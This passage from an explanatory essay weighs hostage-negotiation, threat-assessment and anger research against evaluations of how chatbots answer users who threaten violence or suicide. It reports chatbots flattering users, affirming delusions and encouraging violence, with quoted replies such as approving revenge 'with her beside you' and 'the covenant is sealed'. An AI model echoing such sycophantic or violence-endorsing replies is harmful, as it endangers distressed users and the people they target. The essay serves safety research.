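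In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI also tried to keep the quoted chats out of public view, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request, allowing redactions only for instructions on making weapons and references to other people. She noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, OpenAI had more freedom to call the police in June 2025 than the Act would have allowed.

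Corley has not yet decided whether the complete logs will become public. They would show how much information the reviewers had when they decided not to call the police.

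## Whether negotiation works, and whether it would work in text from a machine

The case for keeping Dan talking assumes that negotiation works for the police. Most negotiators are sure that it does, and they may well be right, but they have little evidence. Grubb writes in a 2023 review chapter that the field has often relied on anecdote and observation rather than data from real call-outs. Much of its other evidence comes from other professions. Her evidence that rapport matters, for example, comes largely from psychotherapy, where researchers who pooled 24 studies found a correlation of 0.26 between the strength of the bond between therapist and client and the success of the treatment. That is a moderate link, and most of those clients had presumably chosen to see a therapist.

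### Why a 95 per cent success rate proves little

According to figures repeated by Poorboy and Quinby, negotiation has ended 95 per cent of critical incidents without injury or death, whereas 78 per cent of police assaults in hostage situations have led to injuries or deaths. *Hostage Situations and Domestic Violence* gives a range of 80 to 95 per cent for negotiation.

Assaults look bad in this comparison partly because assault teams get the worst cases. A commander usually orders an assault when talks have failed or the man has begun to hurt somebody.

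The 95 per cent figure also lacks a comparison group. Many people who barricade themselves in a house would sober up, get tired and come out even if the police only surrounded the place and waited. If 88 of every 100 sieges would end safely that way (an invented number), negotiators who bring 95 to a safe end have made the difference in seven, which is still a good result. If 95 would have ended safely anyway, the negotiators made no difference, yet the published rate would be the same. To find out, a police force would have to choose at random which sieges get negotiators, and no force is likely to agree to that.

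Nobody knows how typical the recorded incidents are. American police forces send reports to the FBI's Hostage and Barricade Database System voluntarily, so the database may not represent the full range of incidents, and it probably contains omissions and coding errors, according to *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*. A force may also be less willing to report a siege it handled badly.

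Most of the record also concerns people who are a danger mainly to themselves. Grubb cites a Scottish study in which 59 per cent of negotiators' call-outs between 2005 and 2008 involved a threat of potentially fatal self-harm. In an American study, 77 per cent of cases involved someone suicidal. Some people are a danger to both themselves and others, as Darren Zhou's messages showed, but a high success rate with suicidal people is weak evidence that negotiation would work with a man who wants to kill his ex-girlfriend.

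Pace, Benning and colleagues used the FBI's database to study which features of an incident were associated with a negotiated ending. Features of the situation generally predicted the result better than features of the person. Negotiations succeeded less often when there were weapons or property damage at the scene, or when the police talked through a bullhorn. They succeeded more often when a trained responder made the first contact, or when the police used what the researchers call a "technological voice", which presumably means mainly the telephone.

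Using a bullhorn may be a sign that a negotiation is already going badly rather than the cause, because police tend to use one when the man inside won't pick up the phone. The finding about trained first contact could mislead in the same way if untrained officers tend to start talking when things are already going wrong. Still, that finding fits what negotiators believe about the opening minutes, and it matters for a chatbot because a chatbot that receives a threat is always the first contact.

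### Whether listening skills make the difference

Training changes how negotiators talk, at least in exercises. Van Hasselt, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Crisis (Hostage) Negotiation Training*, had 45 FBI agents act out a negotiation before and after the bureau's two-week course. Afterwards the agents used nearly all the active listening skills more. Instructors regard trying to solve the person's problem early on as a mistake, and the agents did this less after the course. The study compared the agents with their earlier performance, so some of the gain may come from having done a role-play before. In another FBI study, which Poorboy and Quinby describe, 25 expert negotiators paraphrased, named emotions and mirrored more often than 25 agents with no negotiation training.

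None of this shows that the skills get people out of houses. In Poorboy's survey, 96 per cent of negotiators said they used active listening "always" or "very often". Webster had already checked a similar belief against recordings in *Do Crisis Negotiators Practice What They Preach?* (2004). He collected tapes of 15 experienced Canadian negotiators, each talking to a barricaded person who held no hostage. The incidents lasted about three hours on average. Webster, a police psychologist who trained negotiators, marked whether each turn contained an active listening skill. He expected at least a quarter of the turns to contain one, but only 13 per cent did. About two-thirds of the instances he found were just "uh-huh", "right" and the like.

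Yet the police managed all the incidents successfully. Webster asked what the negotiators did when they weren't following their training. They were asking questions, explaining, suggesting, advising, confronting and warning.

Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the FBI's list of skills includes open questions and "I" messages, and Webster counted neither. He also rated the tapes alone and did not compare negotiations that ended well with those that ended badly. He suggests that timing may matter more than frequency. If so, a chatbot that names an emotion in every reply would be doing it too often, and a user who keeps reading "it sounds like you're feeling" might reasonably conclude that nobody is listening.

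Stronger trials exist for ordinary patrol officers. In Louisville, Kentucky, the criminologist Robin Engel and her colleagues had police divisions take a de-escalation course in random order and used the divisions still waiting as a comparison. Officers used force about 28 per cent less often after the training, and injuries to civilians fell by about a quarter. This is probably the best evidence that teaching police to calm people down reduces force and injuries. However, the course also taught officers to keep their distance, take cover and slow their decisions, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from talking. It also measured violence by the police, whereas the concern here is that Dan will be violent. An earlier review by Engel and others found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mostly from nursing and psychiatry. Their results were generally encouraging, but their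 designs were weak.

### What transcripts of hostage crises show

In *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome*, Taylor and Thomas studied transcripts of nine American hostage crises, four of which ended peacefully through negotiation and five of which did not. Software counted how often each speaker used 18 kinds of word, such as articles, negations, present-tense verbs and words for positive emotion. The researchers then measured how closely the negotiator's use of these words matched the hostage-taker's, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match).

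Matching averaged 0.46 in the successful negotiations and 0.05 in the failures. It also swung between close and very slight in the failures, while it stayed steady in the successes. In the successful talks, the hostage-taker tended to take up the negotiator's focus on the present, on causes and on anything positive. In the failed ones, the hostage-taker set the tone, often saying "no" and "I" and talking a lot about how far apart the two sides were.

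The difference is large, but it comes from only nine crises. The statistical test treats the 18 kinds of word, rather than the crises, as the data points, so it gives weaker evidence about other crises than it appears to. The cause could also run the other way, because a man who has begun to change his mind may start to sound like the person he is talking to.

The study does not support copying a user's last sentence. When Taylor and Thomas compared each remark with the reply to it, they found almost as much matching in failed negotiations as in successful ones (0.04 against 0.05). In later experiments, reported in *The Cooperation Link* (2019), matching went with better results when the two sides were cooperating as equals or competing with unequal power, so it is not a method for every negotiation.

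Culture also affects how hostage-takers negotiate. In *Interaction Patterns in Crisis Negotiations*, Giebels and Taylor (2009) used 25 hostage negotiations to compare hostage-takers from "low-context" cultures, where people tend to state their meaning outright, with those from "high-context" cultures, where more depends on the relationship and the setting. The low-context group argued their case more and were more willing to answer an argument with a compromise. They also made more threats, especially early on. The high-context group threatened less but were more likely to answer a threat with one of their own. *The Cultural Dimension of Uncertainty Avoidance Impacts Police-Civilian Interaction* suggests that more formal language, with more emphasis on laws and rules, can help when the person comes from a culture that dislikes uncertainty.

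A police force can look for a negotiator who shares the man's language and background, but a chatbot will probably use much the same friendly, informal manner with users in Florida and Namyangju unless its developer has considered how their backgrounds differ. The research doesn't yet show what the developer should do instead, because Giebels and Taylor studied how people responded during the talks rather than how the sieges ended.

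### Wordings that people resist or accept

Elizabeth Stokoe, Rein Sikveland and Heidi Kevoe-Feldman use conversation analysis, in which researchers go through recordings of real conversations line by line to see how each remark affects the next. In *Should police negotiators ask to ‘talk’ or ‘speak’ to persons in crisis?*, Sikveland and Stokoe (2019) analysed 31 hours of British negotiations from 14 cases. People were more likely to openly reject a proposal to "talk" than one to "speak". "Talk" seems to invite judgements about whether talking is any use.

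*A cry for “help”?* reports that people in crisis typically turned down offers of "help", but negotiators made progress when they proposed that matters could be "sorted out".

Challenging a suicidal person's reasoning can bring about a turn for the better, even though trainers tell negotiators not to challenge a person in crisis. *Overcoming suicidal persons' resistance using productive communicative challenges during police crisis negotiations* (Sikveland, Kevoe-Feldman and Stokoe, 2020) shows this with British police recordings and American emergency calls. In The Psychologist's *Crisis Talk book launch* (2023), Kevoe-Feldman describes a suicidal caller who mentioned that his girlfriend was going to have a baby. The call taker replied, "Isn't that a reason to not jump?"

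The danger in these studies was real, which gives them a great advantage over role-plays. But they can't show that different words would have changed the outcome, because negotiators didn't choose their words at random. They are also mostly about suicidal people, so their advice may not apply to people who threaten others.

The challenge seems likely to transfer, because it relies on something the person has already said matters to him. "Sort it out" is a worse fit. To a man on a bridge, it suggests practical steps, but Dan may believe killing Leah is how to sort it out. In Britain, to "sort someone out" can also mean to beat them up. The difference between "talk" and "speak" probably matters least, because it concerns people who don't want to engage with the police, and Dan opened the chat himself.

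The evidence about threats to others is mainly anecdotal. Colin Harper, who used to lead Police Scotland's negotiators, recalls that an officer at a barricaded siege tried "you and I speaking about what's happened" and met no resistance. Chula Rupasinha, a former police negotiator, describes an armed domestic siege where local officers had spent hours saying sensible things in a good tone without success. When Rupasinha walked up, the man guessed that he was the negotiator, and within moments it was clear that the man would come out. Rupasinha says he "had done nothing". He thinks the man was looking for an excuse to change his mind without losing face, and that a new person who didn't look like the other officers gave him one.

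If Rupasinha is right, the exact words may matter less than whether they leave the person a dignified way out. A model can offer one fairly easily. If Dan really has been drinking, it could say, "You could tell your sister you've had a few drinks and shouldn't have the car." He could then hand over his keys without admitting to anything else.

### From voice to text

Grubb describes a calm, soft voice as central to de-escalation. She also cites a claim that people convey about 90 per cent of emotional information in spoken English without words. That figure seems too exact for anyone to have measured, but a text chat does lose the speaker's tone of voice.

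Several experiments suggest that negotiation can still be partly effective in text. In one of the two reported in *Communication Error Management in Law Enforcement Interactions* (2018), 184 students played thieves who had barricaded themselves in. They received online messages presented as coming from a police negotiator, but didn't know that the messages followed a fixed script. For some students, the script included an error about a fact or about what they were feeling, followed by a reply that accepted the error, apologised for it or contradicted the student.

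The negotiator's mistakes did no measurable harm to trust or rapport in the siege scenario, and the students told the negotiator more after a mistake. Oostinga, who led this research, explains that people share more because they want to show why the officer is wrong. The negotiator's response to the error mattered more than the error itself. Contradicting the student threatened rapport and made hostility worse, while apologizing worked best to regain trust.

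This is useful for a chatbot, which is bound to misread people. If Dan objects that the model has named the wrong feeling, the model should apologize, say it got that wrong, and ask what happened, rather than argue that his earlier message gave that impression. Users notice such slips. In *Communication errors in online interactions*, Kontogianni and colleagues found that their 191 British and Chinese participants were sensitive to even subtle missteps in brief online exchanges.

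A model may have one small advantage after making a mistake. In a training exercise from the same line of research, Dutch police and probation officers felt more stress after making an error in a crisis negotiation. A model doesn't get flustered in quite that way, but its mistake stays in the text it reads before each new reply and can lead it to make more.

The negotiator in the text-message experiment that CREST describes was also a script. When it went through the usual stages before making a request, more than half of the volunteers complied. A language model can respond to what a person writes, so it ought to be able to do at least as well.

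These experiments differ from Dan's situation in two large ways. First, the volunteers were pretending. A student who "surrenders" gives up nothing, and no student had spent months hating a real person. Second, the volunteers had every reason to think that an officer was writing to them, or to imagine one. When a negotiator writes "I am here for you", a person can believe that somebody got out of bed and drove over, but Dan knows that a chatbot did not. The same sentence might still comfort him, or it might insult him, and we can't tell which from these studies.

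### Language models with angry people

A model can stay polite when people are abusive. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested this before its main experiment, in practice conversations where simulated participants sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both civil and abusive messages. The study scored every reply for toxicity, and the highest score was 0.27, well within the range it treated as harmless. The replies to real participants later followed the same pattern. The model stayed civil, which the Oceanside negotiator failed to do, but these results don't show that its replies calmed anyone down.

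Some evidence suggests that chatting with an AI can make a real person feel a little better. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), people discussed a stressful situation with a chatbot that helped them see it differently. Their self-rated stress fell by an average of 0.29 points, and their messages became more positive during the chat. The effect varied a lot from person to person. The participants were stressed rather than hostile, and people often feel better after writing about a problem, regardless of who reads it.

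The study closest to the question is *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026). Nonviolent Communication, a method Marshall Rosenberg developed for handling disputes, has much in common with what negotiators do. The researchers turned it into a page of instructions for a model to acknowledge the user's feelings without endorsing blame, avoid guessing at other people's motives, and ask questions before giving advice.

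They tested the instructions on three small models, using 500 invented disputes about work, family, romance and neighbours. Another language model played the angry user for five turns, and a further model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the user ended up calmer, angrier or much the same. The table gives the share of conversations in which the user ended up angrier, first with ordinary instructions and then with the new ones.

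| Model giving the replies | Easiest user | Middling user | Most stubborn user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 5.4% → 2.8% | 26.0% → 20.0% | 64.4% → 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.6% → 1.2% | 34.6% → 31.0% | 70.0% → 62.0% |
| Mistral | 3.8% → 1.4% | 18.4% → 17.6% | 83.8% → 76.4% |

The new instructions helped in all nine combinations, though sometimes only slightly. When Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same conversations, it also scored the new instructions higher on average in all nine. But more than half of the conversations with the most stubborn user, the one who most resembles Dan, still ended worse than they began.

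The study's weakness is that no people took part. The researchers used three models of different sizes to play the user and found that the largest was the hardest to calm, though they hadn't told it to be stubborn. A simulated user may also soften more readily than a real person would, because gentle replies usually follow gentle remarks in the text it learned from.

Sun and colleagues print an example that shows how slight an improvement can be. A manager is furious about an employee's missed deadline. After talking to the ordinary model, he worries that the employee won't take the matter seriously. After talking to the model with the new instructions, he writes, "I appreciate the suggestions, but I'm still worried". The researchers call the first conversation stagnant and the second a significant de-escalation. The manager does sound more constructive in the second, but a human reader might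 give the two similar scores.

Nobody in these disputes threatened violence, and some of the instructions would need changing for someone who did. The model is instructed to avoid saying what the user "must" do and not to judge who is right. That is good advice for a dispute about a deadline, but when there is a shotgun in the car, the model has to be able to say plainly that Dan must not go.

Police trainers have begun to use similar simulations. *DeEscalWild* (2026) describes one in which a language model plays the civilian and another plays an officer who applies standard de-escalation techniques. Although an active police trainer and a crisis intervention specialist advised on the design, two language models still decide whether the officer has calmed the civilian. That may be good enough for practice, since a recruit can learn from a clumsy simulation, but it is much weaker as evidence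 about people.

Trials of chatbots with angry people are hard to find. Running one with armed, angry men would be unethical, but a milder version is feasible. Researchers could ask volunteers to describe a real grievance that still makes them angry, then randomly assign them to a model that listens as a negotiator would, a model that declines to engage and suggests someone to call, or a chat of the same length about something dull. The dull chat is essential because anger fades by itself, so without that comparison even an ineffective chatbot would appear to work. The researchers should measure the volunteers' anger at the end of the conversation and again the next day, since people who leave calm can become angry again.

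## Whether a sympathetic chatbot calms violent thoughts or strengthens them

Negotiators acknowledge a person's anger without endorsing his grievance or his plan. The case for keeping Dan talking depends on a chatbot being able to do the same, even when Dan badly wants it to take his side.

### What chatbots said to people with violent thoughts

The most direct evidence comes from Moore and colleagues' study of 391,562 messages in 19 people's chat logs. For each of the 82 messages they had confirmed as violent, they looked at how the chatbot responded within the next three messages.

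The chatbot validated the user's feelings in 59.6 per cent of cases, as a negotiator would, but it discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent. It discouraged self-harm 56.4 per cent of the time after suicidal messages, so it was able to object to a dangerous plan.

It is less clear how often the chatbot encouraged violence. The main text of the March 2026 paper gives 17 per cent, but its chart and the authors' later summary, which cites the published conference version, both give 33.3 per cent. The higher figure is probably right. The 17 per cent looks like the rate for discouraging violence, 16.7 per cent, rounded and used by mistake. If so, the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts about twice as often as it discouraged them.

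All of these percentages are rough because a language model labelled the chatbot's messages, and people often disagreed with its labels. They checked ten messages labelled as encouraging violence, ten as discouraging it, and ten as validating violent feelings, and agreed with three in each group. The checked messages came from all over the logs, so the labels may be more accurate just after a user has threatened someone, but nobody has shown this.

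The sample is also too unusual to show how often chatbots encourage violence in general. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and only two of the 19 wrote five or more of the violent messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Jared Moore, who led the study, called conversations about violence "edge cases" even within this group, according to Futurism.

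They do show how it can happen. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible or die trying. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first. It told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, he should do it "with her beside you". The first suggestion might have delayed him, which a negotiator would want. But the chatbot treated the girlfriend's killing as a fact and then approved of revenge for it.

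### How sympathy turns into agreement

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which replies are better, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them*, Moore said that chatbots are "trained to be overly enthusiastic", and that they often present delusional thoughts in a positive light and dismiss evidence against them.

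In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how such agreement affects real quarrels. People discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly, which suggests that a company relying on users' ratings could easily make the problem worse. These were ordinary quarrels, and a man who is surer that he is right doesn't usually become violent, but a negotiator would still want Dan to become less sure.

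Occasional agreement may be enough to do harm. PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds* describes a simulation in which an ideally rational user talks to a chatbot for a hundred turns. Even when the chatbot flattered the user only one time in ten, the user was significantly more likely to end up 99 per cent sure of something false. A chatbot that made things up at random equally often did less damage because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion. The simulation is very simple, as The Decoder points out, and reduces a complicated belief to a yes-or-no question. It shows that even a careful thinker could be misled this way, but not how often real people are.

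Reflective summaries, a standard listening skill, are another weak point. They made up 36.3 per cent of the chatbot's messages in the logs. Moore and colleagues often saw the chatbot rephrase what a user had said, add to it, and then tell the user how important it was. The chatbot can easily drop the words "you believe" from a summary, and the user then reads his own suspicion as something the chatbot has confirmed.

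Suppose Dan writes, "Leah and her new man have been planning this for a year. They want me gone. I have to get them first." The table compares two invented sets of replies. The chatbot's lines follow patterns the researchers found in the logs.

| What the reply deals with | A chatbot that agrees too easily | A trained negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| His feelings | "Of course you're furious. Anyone would be." | "You sound frightened as well as angry." |
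| His belief | "They spent a year planning to take your home." | "So you believe they've been planning this together." |
| His plan | "You have every right to protect yourself." | "When you say 'get them first', do you mean kill them?" |
| Other people | "I'm the only one who sees what they're doing to you." | "Who could come and sit with you tonight?" |

The negotiator doesn't tell Dan that he is wrong about the year of planning. She has no evidence either way, and arguing would probably make him defend his belief. The chatbot's four lines are dangerous, but a safety filter that checks for practical help with violence could miss them all because none mentions a weapon or an address.

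Chatbots may also object less to violence and self-harm as a conversation gets longer. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed stretches of the same logs to newer models and recorded their replies. The more of the earlier conversation OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had, the less often it discouraged violence. Adding 350 earlier messages also made it more likely to fail to discourage self-harm, which it did in 41.1 per cent of replies, up from 30.0 per cent.

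This may be partly because the earlier messages contained bad replies for the model to imitate. But when the researchers allowed for that, another hundred messages still lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four percentage points. They found no clear effect on how often the model encouraged harm, so the long conversation seems mainly to have made it object less often. A model that remembers more can detect that Dan has threatened Leah every night for a month, but the long history may also make it less likely to object.

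A model can also reason its way into playing along. Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, writes out its reasoning before it replies, and in many of the harmful cases that reasoning treated the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. That is often a reasonable guess, since what people with delusions about AI write can read like fantasy fiction. One of the 19 people began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The model could ask, "Is this a story, or are you thinking of doing it?"

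### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had a long history of mental health problems. He had posted many hours of video of his ChatGPT conversations, which Julie Jargon and Sam Kessler reviewed for *The Wall Street Journal*.

In those videos, Soelberg suspected that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him by putting a drug in his car's air vents. ChatGPT said that it believed him, and that his mother's involvement would make the betrayal worse. When his mother got angry at him for switching off a printer they shared, ChatGPT suggested that she was reacting like someone protecting a surveillance device. It also assured him that he wasn't crazy. It did once suggest that he contact emergency services about the supposed poisoning.

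Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT strengthened Soelberg's delusions and turned them against his mother, that this helped to cause her death, and that OpenAI had cut short its safety testing of the model. The videos support the first claim fairly well, since viewers can read ChatGPT agreeing with him. They can't show that he would have spared her if it had disagreed, and they contain no evidence about OpenAI's testing.

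The published chats contain no discussion of killing her. Soelberg chose which ones to post, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest, so he may have discussed it elsewhere. But if he didn't, a rule requiring the model to be careful once a user makes a threat would never have applied. The model needed to avoid taking his side earlier, when he was talking about the printer.

A negotiator could have responded to the poisoning story without confirming it or calling him mad. The negotiator might have said, "It must be frightening to think someone in your own house wants to hurt you," and then asked whether he felt safe there, how he was sleeping and whom he trusted. His answers might have shown that Adams was the one in danger.

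### Whether venting helps

Research on venting mostly contradicts the common belief that letting anger out reduces it. A chatbot therefore probably wouldn't help Dan by asking him to describe everything Leah had done.

The psychologist Brad Bushman tested whether venting calms anger in a 2002 experiment with 600 students. Each received insulting comments on an essay, supposedly from another student. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and the rest sat quietly for a couple of minutes. The first group ended up the angriest and was the most aggressive when Bushman let the students blast the other student with loud noise. Those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive.

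In 2024 Kjærvik and Bushman combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. They compared activities that excite the body, such as jogging or hitting things, with activities that calm it, such as slow breathing, muscle relaxation and meditation. Calming activities lowered anger and aggression by 0.63 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Activities that excite the body made almost no difference on average (0.02), though jogging tended to increase anger and ball games to reduce it. The calming activities worked whether a person or a digital programme taught them, so a chatbot may be able to teach them too.

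Talking about a grievance doesn't fit neatly into either group. Dan might calm down as he types, or his heart might pound as he goes over the moment he saw the other man's car. The review suggests paying attention to which is happening. If his messages are getting shorter and angrier, the chatbot would do better to suggest something calming than to ask for more details.

The listener's response also matters. In a 2012 experiment, Frédéric Nils and Bernard Rimé had people watch an upsetting film and then talk about it. Sympathetic listeners helped them feel less alone, but the listeners who eased their distress were those who helped them see the film differently. People can therefore find a conversation comforting and still be just as upset about what happened. Friends can even make each other worse by going over the same troubles together, which psychologists call co-rumination. The Decoder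 mentions co-rumination as a human parallel to what happens with chatbots.

A chatbot should still let Dan tell his story. A negotiator asks "What happened?" early because she needs to know, and because a man who feels that nobody has heard him will probably keep repeating himself. But one telling is usually enough. The chatbot should then summarise what he said as his view, and ask about something other than Leah's behaviour. If he starts the story again, it could write, "I remember what you told me about the house. Before we talk about it again, could you put the phone down and breathe slowly for two minutes?" Some angry people will find that patronising, but there is better evidence that slow breathing calms people than that retelling a grievance does.

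### How newer models respond to threats

*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, includes one of the few tests that use real conversations to examine how newer models respond to threats against others. The researchers took short stretches of the logs, mostly about 20 messages long. At each user message, they asked the new model for a reply, then continued from the original transcript rather than from that reply. Another language model judged the replies. The table gives the share of replies that encouraged or assisted violence and the share that discouraged it.

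| Model | Encouraged or assisted | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Original chats | 14.6% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.7% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 14.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o on both measures, so a company can reduce this problem. Grok 4.20 discouraged violence more often than Claude did, but it also encouraged violence about as often as the original chatbots had, so a model that often objects isn't necessarily safe.

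These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had encouraged or discouraged violence, and all came from four people. Not every message in a stretch is about violence, so a good model needn't discourage it in every reply. Small differences, such as the one between Claude and Gemini, mean little.

Claude's result is still surprising, because Claude did best in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. But Claude started each conversation afresh in that test, while in the replayed logs it took over after an earlier chatbot had been agreeing with a deluded person for several turns, and it may have continued the pattern. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that a model might never reach that point in a conversation of its own. But people do paste old chats into new chatbots, and several of the 19 participants pasted in messages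 meant to bring back a particular personality.

Two of the replies show how much models can differ. One user, writing about OpenAI's Sam Altman, offered a Grok model "Altman's blood for yours". It answered that "the covenant is sealed" and added that this was not a metaphor. In another conversation, a user demanded a yes or no answer on whether a certain woman must die. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, began much as a negotiator would, by saying no, explaining that it couldn't help with calls for someone to be killed, and asking who she was and what was going on.

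### What tests about suicide can add

The most recent tests of crisis conversations are about suicide. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play six people in crisis, from a teenage boy to an elderly person. Each character talked with several chatbots at two stages, first when the character had thoughts of suicide but no plan, and then when the character had a method or a time in mind. The 960 conversations ran 20 turns each.

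OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did best, behaving harmfully an average of 2.1 and 1.4 times per conversation, for instance by agreeing with a harmful belief or brushing the danger aside. Grok 4.3 did so 12 times. Character.AI and Replika, which offer companions rather than assistants, ranged from 12 to about 17 times, depending on the character. The companions were also more likely to glorify suicide, push the user towards it or give instructions once the user had a plan, when they should have been most careful.

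In the other test, Nepal, Heo and colleagues examined what chatbots do when a user turns down help (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

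Nearly every chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply, but they varied widely in how long they kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after one refusal, whereas Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help didn't always ignore the danger. The Claude models kept asking about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation, but once the subject had changed it asked about safety in only 0.7 per cent of its replies. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, as one Claude model did when it told a user, "I'm here, and I'm not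 going anywhere."

Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged users to seek help, only 2 per cent asked what was stopping them. This finding probably applies to threats as well, because people who threaten others also have reasons for refusing help. Dan said that his sister would call the police. If the model only tells him again to see her, it ignores that reason. It could ask what he thinks would happen if she did call, and whether he would rather hand his keys to someone else.

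Other findings may not carry over. A suicidal person who refuses help is mainly risking his own life, and there are decent arguments for respecting his wishes once he has heard the offer. Dan is refusing help that would protect Leah, who has had no say, so the model has a stronger reason to persist with him. A crisis line is also easier to recommend than the police, whom Dan has good reason to fear.

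Models may also respond worse to threats of violence than the suicide results suggest. *DelusionEval* tested 18 model settings, and all of them discouraged self-harm more often than violence. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 47.4 per cent for self-harm and 16.0 per cent for violence, though the size of the gap is uncertain because the two figures come from different conversations. Companies have worked on suicide for longer and more publicly than on violence. Nobody has yet repeated the refusal test with users who threaten someone else, although this would mainly require changing the opening messages.

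## How well real danger can be told from talk

Even if a model talks well with Dan, somebody still has to judge whether he means to kill Leah. Threat assessors have studied such judgements since the 1990s, and they learned early on that the people who make threats are often not the people who attack.

### Making a threat and posing one

Much of the evidence comes from a US Secret Service study that Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil published in 1999. They examined all 83 people they knew had attacked a prominent public figure in the United States, or approached one in order to attack, between 1949 and 1996. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police beforehand, according to Vossekuil, Borum and colleagues in *Preventing Targeted Violence Against Judicial Officials and Courts*. But two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something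 in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

*Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) distinguishes making a threat from posing one. Someone makes a threat by saying they will hurt a person, and poses one by taking steps towards doing it, such as following the person or practising with a gun. Some people do both, but many who make threats never pose one, and some attackers make no threat beforehand.

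Their opening example is John Salvi. In April 1993, at a protest outside a doctor's home in Massachusetts, Salvi told an anti-abortion organiser that the man who had just murdered a doctor in Florida was a hero. He had threatened no one, but she was worried enough to mention him to a police officer that day. In December 1994 he shot seven people at two clinics, killing two. Software that looks for threats would probably not have flagged his remark, and other people presumably said similar things that year without going on to shoot anyone.

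A threat is no reason to feel reassured. Police take threats against presidents and judges seriously, and Vossekuil and colleagues accept that a prompt response may have stopped many of the people who made them from attacking. A study of attackers would then miss those people. Results also vary between groups. *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011), a review of research on people who pursue public figures, discusses attackers separately from people who only make a troubling approach, partly because studies of the two groups sometimes disagree.

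Threats against a partner or former partner are more ominous. In 11 American cities, Jacquelyn Campbell and her colleagues compared women whose partners had killed them with women whose partners had abused but not killed them. A threat to kill was associated with roughly 15 times the odds of being killed. Some of that difference must come from other dangers in the same homes, but given these figures, it would be a mistake to dismiss Dan's threat because assassins rarely make threats.

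Dan also hasn't threatened Leah directly. He has told a chatbot about her, which makes him more like the two-thirds of attackers in the Secret Service's study who communicated about their targets than the fewer than a tenth who threatened them directly. Threat assessors use the term leakage when someone tells a third party about an intent to harm before acting. Whether a chatbot counts as a third party or as a diary is unclear, but either way, the Secret Service's finding about direct threats is a poor reason to ignore what people tell a chatbot.

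The same research shows how a profile of past attackers can fail. In 1975, the accepted profile of an American assassin was a slightly built man between 20 and 40, born abroad, unemployed and delusional. Sara Jane Moore, who shot at President Ford that year, was a stocky woman in her mid-forties, born in the United States, with a full-time job as an accountant and no history of delusions. Vossekuil and colleagues therefore want assessors to focus far more on what a person has been doing lately than on how much he resembles earlier attackers. Software that learns what past attackers sounded like could make the same sort of mistake as the 1975 profile.

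### From grievance to preparation

Assessors often describe an attack as the end of a pathway. In Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston's 2003 version, a person has a grievance, comes to see violence as the answer, plans, prepares, gets close to the target and attacks. Most people with a grievance never reach the second step, and people can turn back at any point.

Susan Klat, a nurse in San Diego, appears to have gone from threatening violence to preparing for it. She lost custody of her daughter around 1992, sued the county and the state, and petitioned the US Supreme Court. In February 1996 she wrote to the Court that "casualties such as the Oklahoma bombing" seemed to be the only way to get its attention. She reportedly told colleagues that she would shoot the justices if they refused her case, and in June they refused it. In August she left for a nursing job near Washington. She visited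 the Court at least twice, signed up for shooting lessons and asked a friend to have her assets sold. The FBI then arrested her, and a court convicted her of threatening the chief justice, but nobody can know whether she would have carried out the shooting.

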